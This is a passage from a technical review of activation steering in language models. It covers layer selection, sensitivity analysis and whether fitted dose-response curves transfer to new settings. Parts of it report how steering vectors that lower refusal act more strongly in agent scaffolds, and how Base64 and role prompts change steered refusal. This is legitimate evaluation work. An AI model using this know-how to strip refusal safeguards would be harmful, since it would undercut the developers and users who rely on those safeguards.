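A high d′ means that examples with and without the behaviour are well separated at that layer, and calculating it requires no steered runs. The researchers tested five behaviours in three models, using 22 layers and strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. A full sweep of these layers and strengths takes 110 runs, while testing only the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15.

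On multiple-choice questions, those 15 runs recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full sweep. Five runs on the best-ranked layer alone recovered a median of 83%. But in 5 of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the top three layers recovered 75% or less of the improvement. In Llama, accuracy on the sycophancy questions fell from 86% to 82% with these layers, while the full sweep reached 88%. With 50 test questions per behaviour, differences of a few points may be noise.

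In open-ended answers, the top three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the researchers used to build the vector. Averaging over all response tokens worked best, and the top-ranked layer alone then recovered 89%. Using only the last token was much less reliable, and the top-ranked layer recovered 33%. To avoid rewarding gibberish, the researchers accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 answers passed a fluency check.

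The two studies disagree about which activations are best for choosing a layer. Robertson and colleagues found that averages over the response usually failed to identify the most effective layers, so they used the end of the prompt. Hundia and colleagues got their most reliable rankings from averages over the response. Their measures, models and behaviours differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but neither measure is safe to rely on for a new vector without a few test runs at other layers. A three-layer search takes 95 fewer runs than a full sweep, and ranking the layers first could save most of those runs even with the extra tests. The saved runs would be enough for several 13-run central composite designs on pairs of vectors.

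## Finding which settings matter most

A fitted surface can also show how much each setting matters, either locally or globally. Local sensitivity is the slope of the outcome with respect to a setting at one operating point, which a developer needs when making a small adjustment to a steered model. To decide which settings are worth testing, an experimenter needs global sensitivity, the share of the outcome's variation that each setting explains over a stated range.

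### The slope at one point

The table gives the slope of the four-parameter logistic from the earlier worked example, which rises from 5% to 85% with a midpoint of 4.

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the trait | 5% | 6% | 45% | 76% | 84% |
| Slope, points per unit of α | 0 | 3.6 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Someone who measured only the slope at zero would conclude that the vector does nothing. The slopes at strengths 1 and 8 are almost the same, but adding four units of strength gains 52 points from 1 and 6 points from 8. We can therefore infer little about the slope near saturation from the slope near zero.

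With two vectors, the slope for one also depends on the strength of the other. On the worked trait surface for vectors A and B, the slope for A is 8 − 12x₁ − 3x₂. This is 23 points per unit when both strengths are at their lowest, 8 at the centre and −7 when both are at their highest.

Some steering studies use an average slope. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit straight line through the log-odds of the target answer at several strengths. This is less fragile than a slope at one point, but it still depends on the range of strengths. With B at its middle strength and equally spaced strengths of A, the line through the trait surface has a slope of 14 when A runs from 1 to 2, 8 from 1 to 3, and 2 from 2 to 3.

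### Sobol indices

The standard global measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, describe an informal way to picture them. Vary all the settings at random, plot the outcome against one of them, divide the plot into narrow vertical strips and average the outcome in each strip. The more these averages differ, the more that setting matters by itself. The first-order index is the variance of the averages as a share of the total:

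Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

The total index adds every interaction that involves the setting. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other settings are known:

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all settings except xᵢ)] / Var(y)

The difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the part due to interactions. A setting with a first-order index near zero can still matter through these interactions. On the surface y = 60 + 8x₁x₂, with both variables uniform between −1 and +1, each vector has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Varying either vector alone from the centre would not change y. First-order indices are therefore suitable for ranking settings, and a total index near zero justifies fixing a setting at any convenient value.

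For the trait surface

60 + 8x₁ + 5x₂ − 6x₁² − 4x₂² − 3x₁x₂

the indices need only arithmetic. If both strengths are uniform on [−1, 1], the variance of x is 1/3, that of x² is 4/45 and that of x₁x₂ is 1/9.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 8²/3 + 6² × 4/45 | 24.5 | 70% |
| Vector B | 5²/3 + 4² × 4/45 | 9.8 | 28% |
| Interaction | 3²/9 | 1.0 | 3% |

The total indices are 72% for A and 30% for B. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Each outcome has its own indices. On the worked coherence surface, the shares are 58% for A, 39% for B and 3% for the interaction.

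### How the range changes the shares

The next table uses the same trait surface with narrower ranges of strength.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Share of A | Share of B | Interaction | Standard deviation of trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 70% | 28% | 3% | 5.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 68% | 31% | 0.2% | 5.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 8% | 88% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 0.6 |

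Restricting A to the upper half of its range reverses the ranking, because the trait score has nearly stopped changing with A there. When both vectors are restricted to their upper halves, the interaction's share of the variance rises to 16%. Its coefficient is still −3, but the total variance is much smaller. A report of Sobol indices should always give the ranges and the total variance.

The range chosen for each variable also affects how much of its influence counts as a main effect and how much as an interaction. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur, 2022) uses a test function that includes the product X₂X₃, with both variables between 0 and 1. Over that range each variable averages 0.5, so raising one raises the product on average, and each has a first-order index of about 0.018. The paper's simulations found this value,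 but its table of exact values lists zero, which would be correct if the variables ranged from −1 to 1 and averaged zero.

If the range extends to where the model breaks down, most of the variation may be between readable and unreadable text. The indices then identify the settings that break the model rather than those that control the trait. Puy and colleagues also warn that variance may be a poor summary when the outcome is highly skewed or has several peaks, as it often is near breakdown. It is better to calculate indices for the trait within the usable range and separate indices for coherence over a wider range.

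### Morris screening and the number of runs

The usual way to estimate Sobol indices is to draw two random lists of N combinations of settings. For each setting, the experimenter also makes a copy of the first list in which that setting's values come from the second. Comparing results from the first list with results from the copy shows the effect of changing only that setting. With k settings this takes N(k + 2) runs, or N(2k + 2) with pairwise interactions, according to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022).

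Morris screening is a first pass that takes fewer runs. It starts from a random combination of settings, changes one setting at a time by a fixed step, and records each change in the outcome, called an elementary effect. Repeating this from r random starting points takes r(k + 1) runs for k settings. The table shows every elementary effect A can have on the worked trait surface when each strength has three levels and the step is one level.

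| Change in A | B low | B middle | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to middle | +17 | +14 | +11 |
| Middle to high | +5 | +2 | −1 |

Morris screening summarises a random sample of these effects by their standard deviation and their average size, ignoring signs so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out. Over all six effects, the average size is 8.3 and the standard deviation is 6.5. For B, they are 5.7 and 4.7. A large standard deviation means that a setting's effect depends on where the step starts, but it doesn't separate curvature (the differences between rows) from interaction (the differences between columns).

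| Method | Runs for 2 settings | Runs for 7 settings | Answers for 7 settings, at 200 prompts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, r = 10 | 30 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Sobol, first-order and total, N = 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 1.8 million |
| Sobol with pairwise interactions, N = 1,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 | 3.2 million |

Few laboratories would generate 1.8 million answers to calculate the indices, but a fitted model makes it possible with far fewer. For two vectors, the 13-run central composite design is enough if the quadratic fits well.

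*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) compared these approaches on a physics model of material strength with ten inputs. Indices from a statistical model fitted to 1,000 runs matched those from two million direct runs. One input by itself explained about 70% of the variation. Morris screening identified the same input with only 44 runs and pointed to the next two most important, but it can't give percentages. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest a Gaussian process when about 10 to 100 runs per input are possible, which would be 70 to 700 runs for seven settings. Their physics model has no random noise, so steering may need more runs.

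### A human evaluation of style vectors

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran the steering study closest to a global sensitivity analysis, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The vector for each emotion was its average activation minus the average for the others, and they added it at every layer. They tested each emotion at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05.

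The study had ten raters for each of its 19 writing prompts, 190 in total. Each person read the texts for all 48 combinations of emotion and strength, and rated each text from 0 to 7 for comprehensibility and for the intensity of each of the six emotions. The table shows effect sizes from the analysis of variance for three of these seven ratings.

| Rating | Emotion steered towards | Strength | Interaction |
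|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 0.346 | 0.488 | 0.108 |
| Perceived disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Perceived joy | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |

The comprehensibility figures are partial eta squared values, so they aren't shares of the total variation, even though they add up to 0.94. Each value is an effect's variation divided by the sum of that variation and the effect's own error. The denominators therefore differ, and the values for disgust add up to 1.145. Strength had a large effect on comprehensibility relative to the noise. Under steering towards disgust, for instance, the average comprehensibility rating fell from 5.83 to 2.77.

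The strength effect for perceived joy averages over all six vectors, but only the joy vector should increase joy. Perceived joy rose from 2.57 to 3.83 with the joy vector and fell from 2.49 to 0.06 with the disgust vector. Much of the successful steering therefore appears in the interaction between strength and vector, and a small strength effect for a perceived emotion doesn't mean that strength is unimportant.

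The published averages allow a calculation closer to Sobol indices. The next table breaks down the variation among the average ratings of the intended emotion at each strength. It omits surprise, which hardly responded to steering.

| Range of strengths | Strength | Emotion | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| 0 to 0.15 | 24% | 71% | 4% |

Diallo and colleagues found that text quality held up to a strength of about 0.15. Within that range, the choice of emotion explains more of the variation than strength does, mainly because raters already saw a lot of joy in the unsteered text. Each average covers only 19 texts, so these shares include some noise, but it is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

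### Including layers, prompts, judges and re-extracted vectors

Diallo and colleagues also report that the effect of a given strength depends strongly on how many layers they steer, so an analysis of strength alone would miss this interaction. Experimenters can analyse other settings in the same way if they define a set of values for each.

| Setting | Values to draw from |
|---|---|
| Strength | The usable range, as a relative dose |
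| Layer | A list of candidate layers, each equally likely |
| Temperature | The range expected in use |
| Prompts | Several separate random sets from the same source |
| Judge | Several judge models, or several versions of the instructions |
| Re-extraction | Several vectors built from different random samples of examples |

Some of these settings are choices and others are samples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random draws from a larger population, but temperature and judge as fixed choices. If re-extraction has a large index, averaging over more extractions will help, but if temperature has one, the experimenter has to pick a temperature and report it.

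Messing's results suggest that the analysis should include the judge as a factor. In a safety test with 141 answers and three judges, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Judges' disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, while prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%. Because the sources of variance differ between tests, each new kind of test needs its own small pilot.

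For a dose-response curve, the judge's interaction with strength matters more than its main effect, because only errors that vary with strength change the curve's shape. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, makes a similar distinction between errors that shift all scores and errors that change their order. Adding a judge takes little compute because it can score existing answers.

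Re-extracting the steering vector should include resampling the questions used to build it, as well as the contrasting prompts. Robertson and colleagues analysed activation differences from 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions. The choice of prompt pair explained about 16% of the variation in direction, and the questions and their interaction with the prompts explained the rest. These percentages describe variation in activation differences, so they don't measure how much the steered behaviour would vary.

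Sobol indices assume that the settings vary independently. This assumption fails if the experimenter allows high strengths only at some layers, or excludes pairs of strengths that make the text incoherent. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for dependent settings. A setting's Shapley value averages the explained variance it adds to every possible group of the other settings, and the values still sum to the total variance.

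### Keeping noise out of the indices

Every total index includes some of the noise from random sampling unless the analysis accounts for it. Suppose each measured trait score on the worked surface has a standard error of 3.5 points. The noise variance is then 12.25, which raises the total variance from 35.3 to 47.5.

| Index | True value | Value with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A, first-order | 70% | 52% |
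| A, total | 72% | 79% |
| B, first-order | 28% | 21% |
| B, total | 30% | 48% |
| Setting with no effect, total | 0% | 26% |

Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, use the last row to correct the others. They add a dummy setting that can't affect the outcome, so its total index, T₀, measures only noise. The corrected indices are

S = S_noisy / (1 − T₀)

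T = (T_noisy − T₀) / (1 − T₀)

For B's total index, this gives (0.48 − 0.26) / 0.74, or 30%. For steering, the dummy setting can be a new random seed. The paper says that noise inflates both kinds of index, but its formula implies that noise makes first-order indices too small. The paper also assumes that noise doesn't depend on the settings, which isn't true of percentages. The formulas still hold for percentages if the noise averages zero at every combination of settings.

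The correction makes the estimates less precise, so it helps to reduce the noise first. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score the same 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation between repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Running the judge at temperature 0 removes most of this noise, but it does not remove any bias in the scores.

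Some repetition is still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination and points out that with only one, noise can't be separated from the highest-order interaction. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the noise variance, which is half the average squared difference between them.

A fitted surface also removes much of the noise, because it estimates the average outcome at each setting. But an analysis of averages can make temperature look unimportant when temperature mainly affects how much the answers vary. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes a second sensitivity analysis with the noise variance as the outcome, which would detect that effect.

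## Testing whether a fitted curve holds in another setting

A fitted curve describes how a model behaves in the setting where the experimenter measured it. Researchers usually tune steering vectors on short chat prompts, but developers may use them in agents or with long system prompts. If the curve doesn't predict behaviour there, the developer needs to know what changed, because that determines whether a different strength will fix the problem.

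### Shifts, height changes and shape changes

A curve can shift along the dose axis, so the same level of behaviour needs a different strength. Its height can change, which puts some levels of the behaviour out of reach at any strength. It can also change shape, usually by becoming steeper or flatter. The table applies each change to the invented vector's curve from the section on curve fitting. That curve rises from 5% to 85%, with a midpoint of 4 and a steepness of 3.

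| Strength α | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 14% | 45% | 76% | 84% |
| Shifted (midpoint 5) | 10% | 32% | 69% | 83% |
| Lower (upper plateau 59%) | 11% | 32% | 53% | 58% |
| Flatter (steepness 1.5) | 26% | 45% | 64% | 76% |

Someone who tests only α = 4 in the new setting and finds 32% can't tell whether the curve has shifted to higher strengths or its plateau has dropped. If the curve has shifted, raising the strength from 4 to 5 brings the rate back to 45%, and every other rate also needs 1.25 times its old strength. If the plateau has dropped, reaching 45% takes a strength of about 5.7, and no strength will reach 76%.

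The next table gives the ratio of effects, new setting to old, with each effect measured as the rise above the unsteered rate.

| Ratio of effects at α = | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lower | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Flatter | 2.35 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A lower plateau gives the same ratio between the two curves at every dose. With a shift, the ratio approaches 1 as both curves level off, but never crosses it. With a flatter curve, the effect would seem amplified at α = 2 and weakened at α = 8. Measuring at a second dose is often enough to tell these changes apart. At α = 8, the shifted and lower curves differ by 16 percentage points, while a rate measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

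### Refusal in chat and in agents

Pinto made this comparison for refusal in six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using some vectors that raised the refusal rate and others that lowered it. The chat setting was a single prompt. The agent setting put the same request inside a ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies that returned fixed results. The scaffold made the prompts three to five times as long. Each of the eight combinations of model and direction used about 200 requests.

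Pinto fitted a logistic curve only if both settings met the dose rule in the section on curve fitting. Older runs on Llama show why the number of doses alone isn't enough. The measured rate was 72% at strength 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32, so the whole transition fell between two neighbouring doses.

The table gives the fitted midpoints, with 95% bootstrap intervals for the shift.

| Model and effect on refusal | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift | Agent midpoint as share of chat |
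|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raise | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raise | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lower | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B, lower | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B, raise | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, raise | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 99% |
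| Starling-7B, lower (excluded) | 7.3 | 6.9 | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.5) | 95% |
| OLMo-2-7B, raise (excluded) | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.4 (18.9 to 21.8) | 222% |

A developer who used the chat strength for an agent would steer Qwen2.5-7B more strongly than intended and Llama more weakly. The difference matters most for vectors that lower refusal. With these, the Qwen2.5-7B agent reached the midpoint at about a third of the chat dose, so a strength that looks fairly harmless in chat could remove much of the agent's refusal behaviour. The last column is better than the raw shift for comparing models. Gemma's raw shift is about 70 times larger than the shift for raising refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, but in both cases the agent reached the midpoint at a little over 60% of the chat dose.

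Pinto calculated effect ratios for the five accepted combinations other than Gemma, which was added to the study later. All five ratios crossed 1 as the dose increased. Llama's rose from 0.07 to 1.11, while the other four fell from between 2.0 and 10.1 to between 0.59 and 0.91. A shift explains why the ratios were so far from 1 at the lowest doses, but a shift alone would not have made them cross 1, so the curves must also have differed in height, shape or starting rate.

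The ratio alone may not even show which way the midpoint moved. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratio for raising refusal was 1.04 at a strength of 53, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions. Pinto found this pair by searching 80 combinations of doses, nine of which had overlapping intervals. Both doses are well above the midpoints, where ratios tend towards 1, so the pair shows that such coincidences are possible but doesn't establish that they are common.

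For the same five combinations, Pinto also tested whether shifting the chat curve sideways or rescaling its height matched the agent data better. Shifting it matched better in all five. After Pinto removed the highest doses, where the comparison between settings becomes unreliable, shifting was clearly better in only three. The shifted curves also didn't match exactly. Llama's shift was 1.25 near the bottom of the curve and 0.78 near the top. A change in midpoint is therefore a good first description of the difference between chat and agents, but an incomplete one.

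### A shift created by broken text

The largest positive shift in the table, +20.4, comes from a bad fit. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal in the agent setting, the measured effect was almost 100% at a strength of 30 and zero at 43. Only 23% of answers were still coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. A logistic curve can fall as well as rise, so the software fitted a falling curve to this drop and put its midpoint at 37.1, between the two doses. The shift is therefore the difference between the strength at which refusals appeared in chat and the strength at which the agent's answers became almost entirely incoherent.

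The weighting made this worse. At a strength of 43, only two of the agent's 200 answers were coherent, too few to calculate an uncertainty. The software replaced the missing value with the smallest uncertainty it allowed, so the least reliable point got the most weight.

Pinto also recorded where the observed rates first crossed the halfway level, without fitting a curve, and got a shift of −3.6. Pinto doesn't treat that as the correct value, because the two methods give opposite signs, and excludes the combination from the main conclusions under a rule that was already in place. The rule rejects a midpoint if it lies above the dose at which the steering vector separates the two settings no better than random vectors of the same length. Starling-7B failed the same rule, and its two estimates also had opposite signs. The signs agreed in the six accepted combinations, so comparing a fitted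 midpoint with the observed crossing is a useful check that takes almost no extra work.

### Can anyone predict the shift?

Differences in activation size don't explain these shifts, so normalising the dose wouldn't remove them. In the five combinations checked, activations in the agent setting were 86% to 91% as long as in chat. That difference alone would lower every agent midpoint by about 9% to 14%, but Llama's midpoint rose by 21%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 37% and 64%. A relative dose is still worth reporting, but it doesn't make a chat curve valid for an agent.

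Another possibility is that a vector built from chat examples suits chat better. In one model, Pinto analysed vectors built from agent-style prompts and found a shift in the same direction, though its size depended on where the examples came from, at least for raising refusal.

Pinto then tried to forecast the shift from measurements that don't require generating text. The forecasts had ranked the first four and then five models perfectly, so before running Gemma's sweep, Pinto recorded a prediction that its shift would be positive and the largest of the six relative to the size of the model's activations. The best-fitting version predicted +56, but the measured shift was −886. Ranking five models perfectly is weak evidence when the researcher developed the method on those same models. Until a forecast works on several new models, the only dependable way to find the new midpoint is to measure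 it.

### How far the agent results reach

The claim that shifts go in both directions depends on Llama alone. The interval for Llama's shift excludes zero when the fit uses every dose. Under a stricter rule that Pinto also registered, which drops the highest doses, the shift is +1.35 and the interval includes zero (−0.03 to 1.59). The study was also less likely to detect positive shifts than negative ones, because a higher agent midpoint is more likely to lie beyond the usable range. One positive result among five models is therefore weak evidence about how often agents need a larger dose. The negative shifts are better supported, with clear results in three models.

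The two prompts differed in more than format, since only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging the model to comply. Some of the shift could come from removing that instruction, especially since the test measured refusal. Pinto planned an experiment to edit the scaffold while keeping the task information fixed, but cancelled it after a preliminary check failed.

All six models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the agents used dummy tools. These results are a good reason to recalibrate, but the percentages in the table shouldn't serve as conversion factors for current models.

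### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average curve can also change because the new setting contains different prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much a vector's effect varies between prompts. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. At a strength of 1, the average log-odds of the target answer rose, but they fell for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

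The mix of prompts can change a curve. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds for two thirds of the prompts and subtracts 1 for the rest, so the average effect is +1. If the proportions are reversed in the new setting, the average effect is zero, even though the vector affects each kind of prompt as before. Raising the strength would push the two groups further apart without raising the average.

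Braun and colleagues found that steering was less reliable when the activation differences between paired examples used to build the vector pointed in varying directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the vector. Both can be checked before any steered run. These checks predict which datasets will be difficult to steer, but not which individual prompts steering will shift the wrong way.

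Braun and colleagues tried building the vectors from seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples, but this didn't solve the problem. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly best. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that vectors from different formats tended to succeed on the same datasets but often not on the same questions. Two vectors with equal average effects can therefore have different effects on a new mix of prompts.

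The figure of one third counts even tiny declines, so it overstates how often steering does noticeable harm. It also comes from one model, one strength and questions with two fixed answers. Still, an earlier study, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found many of the same effects in the wrong direction. It also found that vectors transferred better to changed prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Comparing the model's unsteered behaviour (α = 0) in the two settings is therefore a useful first test of whether a curve is likely to transfer.

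### Letting the strength depend on the context

If prompts need different doses, one solution is to calculate the dose from each activation. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the steering vector fixed at each layer and set its strength to

α = c · h + b

where h is the current activation, and the list of numbers c and the constant b are learned separately for each layer. Training uses ten prompts with model answers and adjusts c and b to make those answers more likely. With c = 0, the method reduces to a constant strength for each layer.

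The evaluation covered 11 tasks, with 50 prompts each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 86.5 with learned strengths and 65.1 with the best constant strength from a grid search. The other three models also improved, by 7.6 to 13.6 points. The table gives scores for five of the tasks, averaged over the four models.

| Task | Constant strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
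| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

A constant strength was good enough for sentiment, style and refusal, the kinds of behaviour most dose-response studies of steering measure. The large gains came on tasks where the model has to do different things at different points in an answer.

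These gains don't show how much prompts differ in the dose they need. The grid search used one constant for all layers, while the learned strengths could also vary between layers. Training on model answers may also teach the task itself. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B with random directions, learned strengths still raised the average score from 32.0 to 72.4, more than the real vectors scored with a constant strength. An existing method that uses the context mainly to decide when to steer scored 67.7, only slightly better than the constant. The fairest baseline for isolating the effect of context is a separate constant for each layer, learned from the same ten examples.

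Learned strengths also need to be tested again in a new setting, because c and b are fitted to one set of prompts. An experimenter can still draw a dose-response curve in each setting by multiplying all the learned strengths by a common factor and varying that factor.

### Fixed strengths under stress

Most developers will choose one strength and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. The researchers choose a strength on calibration data and, if several score about equally, prefer one from a stable stretch of the curve over an isolated peak. They then hold it fixed while they change the prompt. In separate tests, they tell the model that a governance body is evaluating it, replace the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2, and encode the question in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

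The table gives the average probability of the target answer for contrastive activation addition. The Llama models are the chat versions of Llama 2.

| Condition | Llama 7B, hallucination | Llama 13B, refusal | Gemma 7B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, normal prompt | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Steered, normal prompt | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Steered, role prompt | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Steered, new labels | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
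| Steered, Base64 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Role prompts and new labels sometimes weakened the target behaviour and sometimes strengthened it. Encoding the questions in Base64 brought all three scores to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. This is poor evidence about steering, because small models may fail to decode the question. A role prompt might also raise refusal without any steering. The experimenter therefore needs to run the unsteered model on the same altered prompts and subtract its score.

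Ding and colleagues set pass marks for control, general capability and robustness. On refusal, they compared two steering methods in four models, and none of the eight combinations passed all three. Only contrastive activation addition in Gemma 7B passed on robustness, mainly because of how robustness is scored. The test divides the worst score under stress by the normal score and requires at least 0.80. If the worst score is 0.5, the level of guessing, any method with a normal score of 0.625 or less will pass. Gemma passed with 0.48/0.58, or 0.83, because steering had achieved little under normal conditions.

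Testing at a fixed strength is realistic for deployment, but like a ratio of effects, it can't show why an effect changed. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 under the role prompt could mean that the model needs slightly stronger steering, or that the prompt limits what steering can achieve. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one strength doesn't show the full trade-off. Testing a few more strengths under the worst realistic prompt would show whether recalibration can help.

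### A validation checklist

1. Before collecting data in the new setting, write down what the old curve predicts at each dose and how large an error is acceptable.
2. Run the unsteered model in both settings on the same requests. If the rates differ a lot, expect the curve to change.
3. Run a short pilot in the new setting, then a sweep with at least five doses over a fourfold range, including doses on both sides of the midpoint. Add several random vectors of the same length.
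4. Plot coherence beside the behaviour. Refit the curve without the doses that fail the coherence threshold, and reject a midpoint that depends on them.
5. Check that the fitted midpoint and the observed halfway crossing imply a shift in the same direction.
6. Try the old curve unchanged, then let only its midpoint move, then only its upper plateau, and finally refit everything. Keep the simplest version that predicts new prompts within the acceptable error.
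7. Report the new midpoint as a percentage of the old one, with a bootstrap interval over whole prompts, and give the change in the upper plateau separately.
8. Count the prompts that move the wrong way, and check whether they have something in common.
9. For a response surface, rerun the predicted best combination, one combination near the breakdown limit and a few points between them. Two midpoints can move by different amounts, so don't rescale all the strengths by one factor without testing it.
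10. Choose the working strength from the new curve, and repeat the checks when the model, system prompt or tools change.
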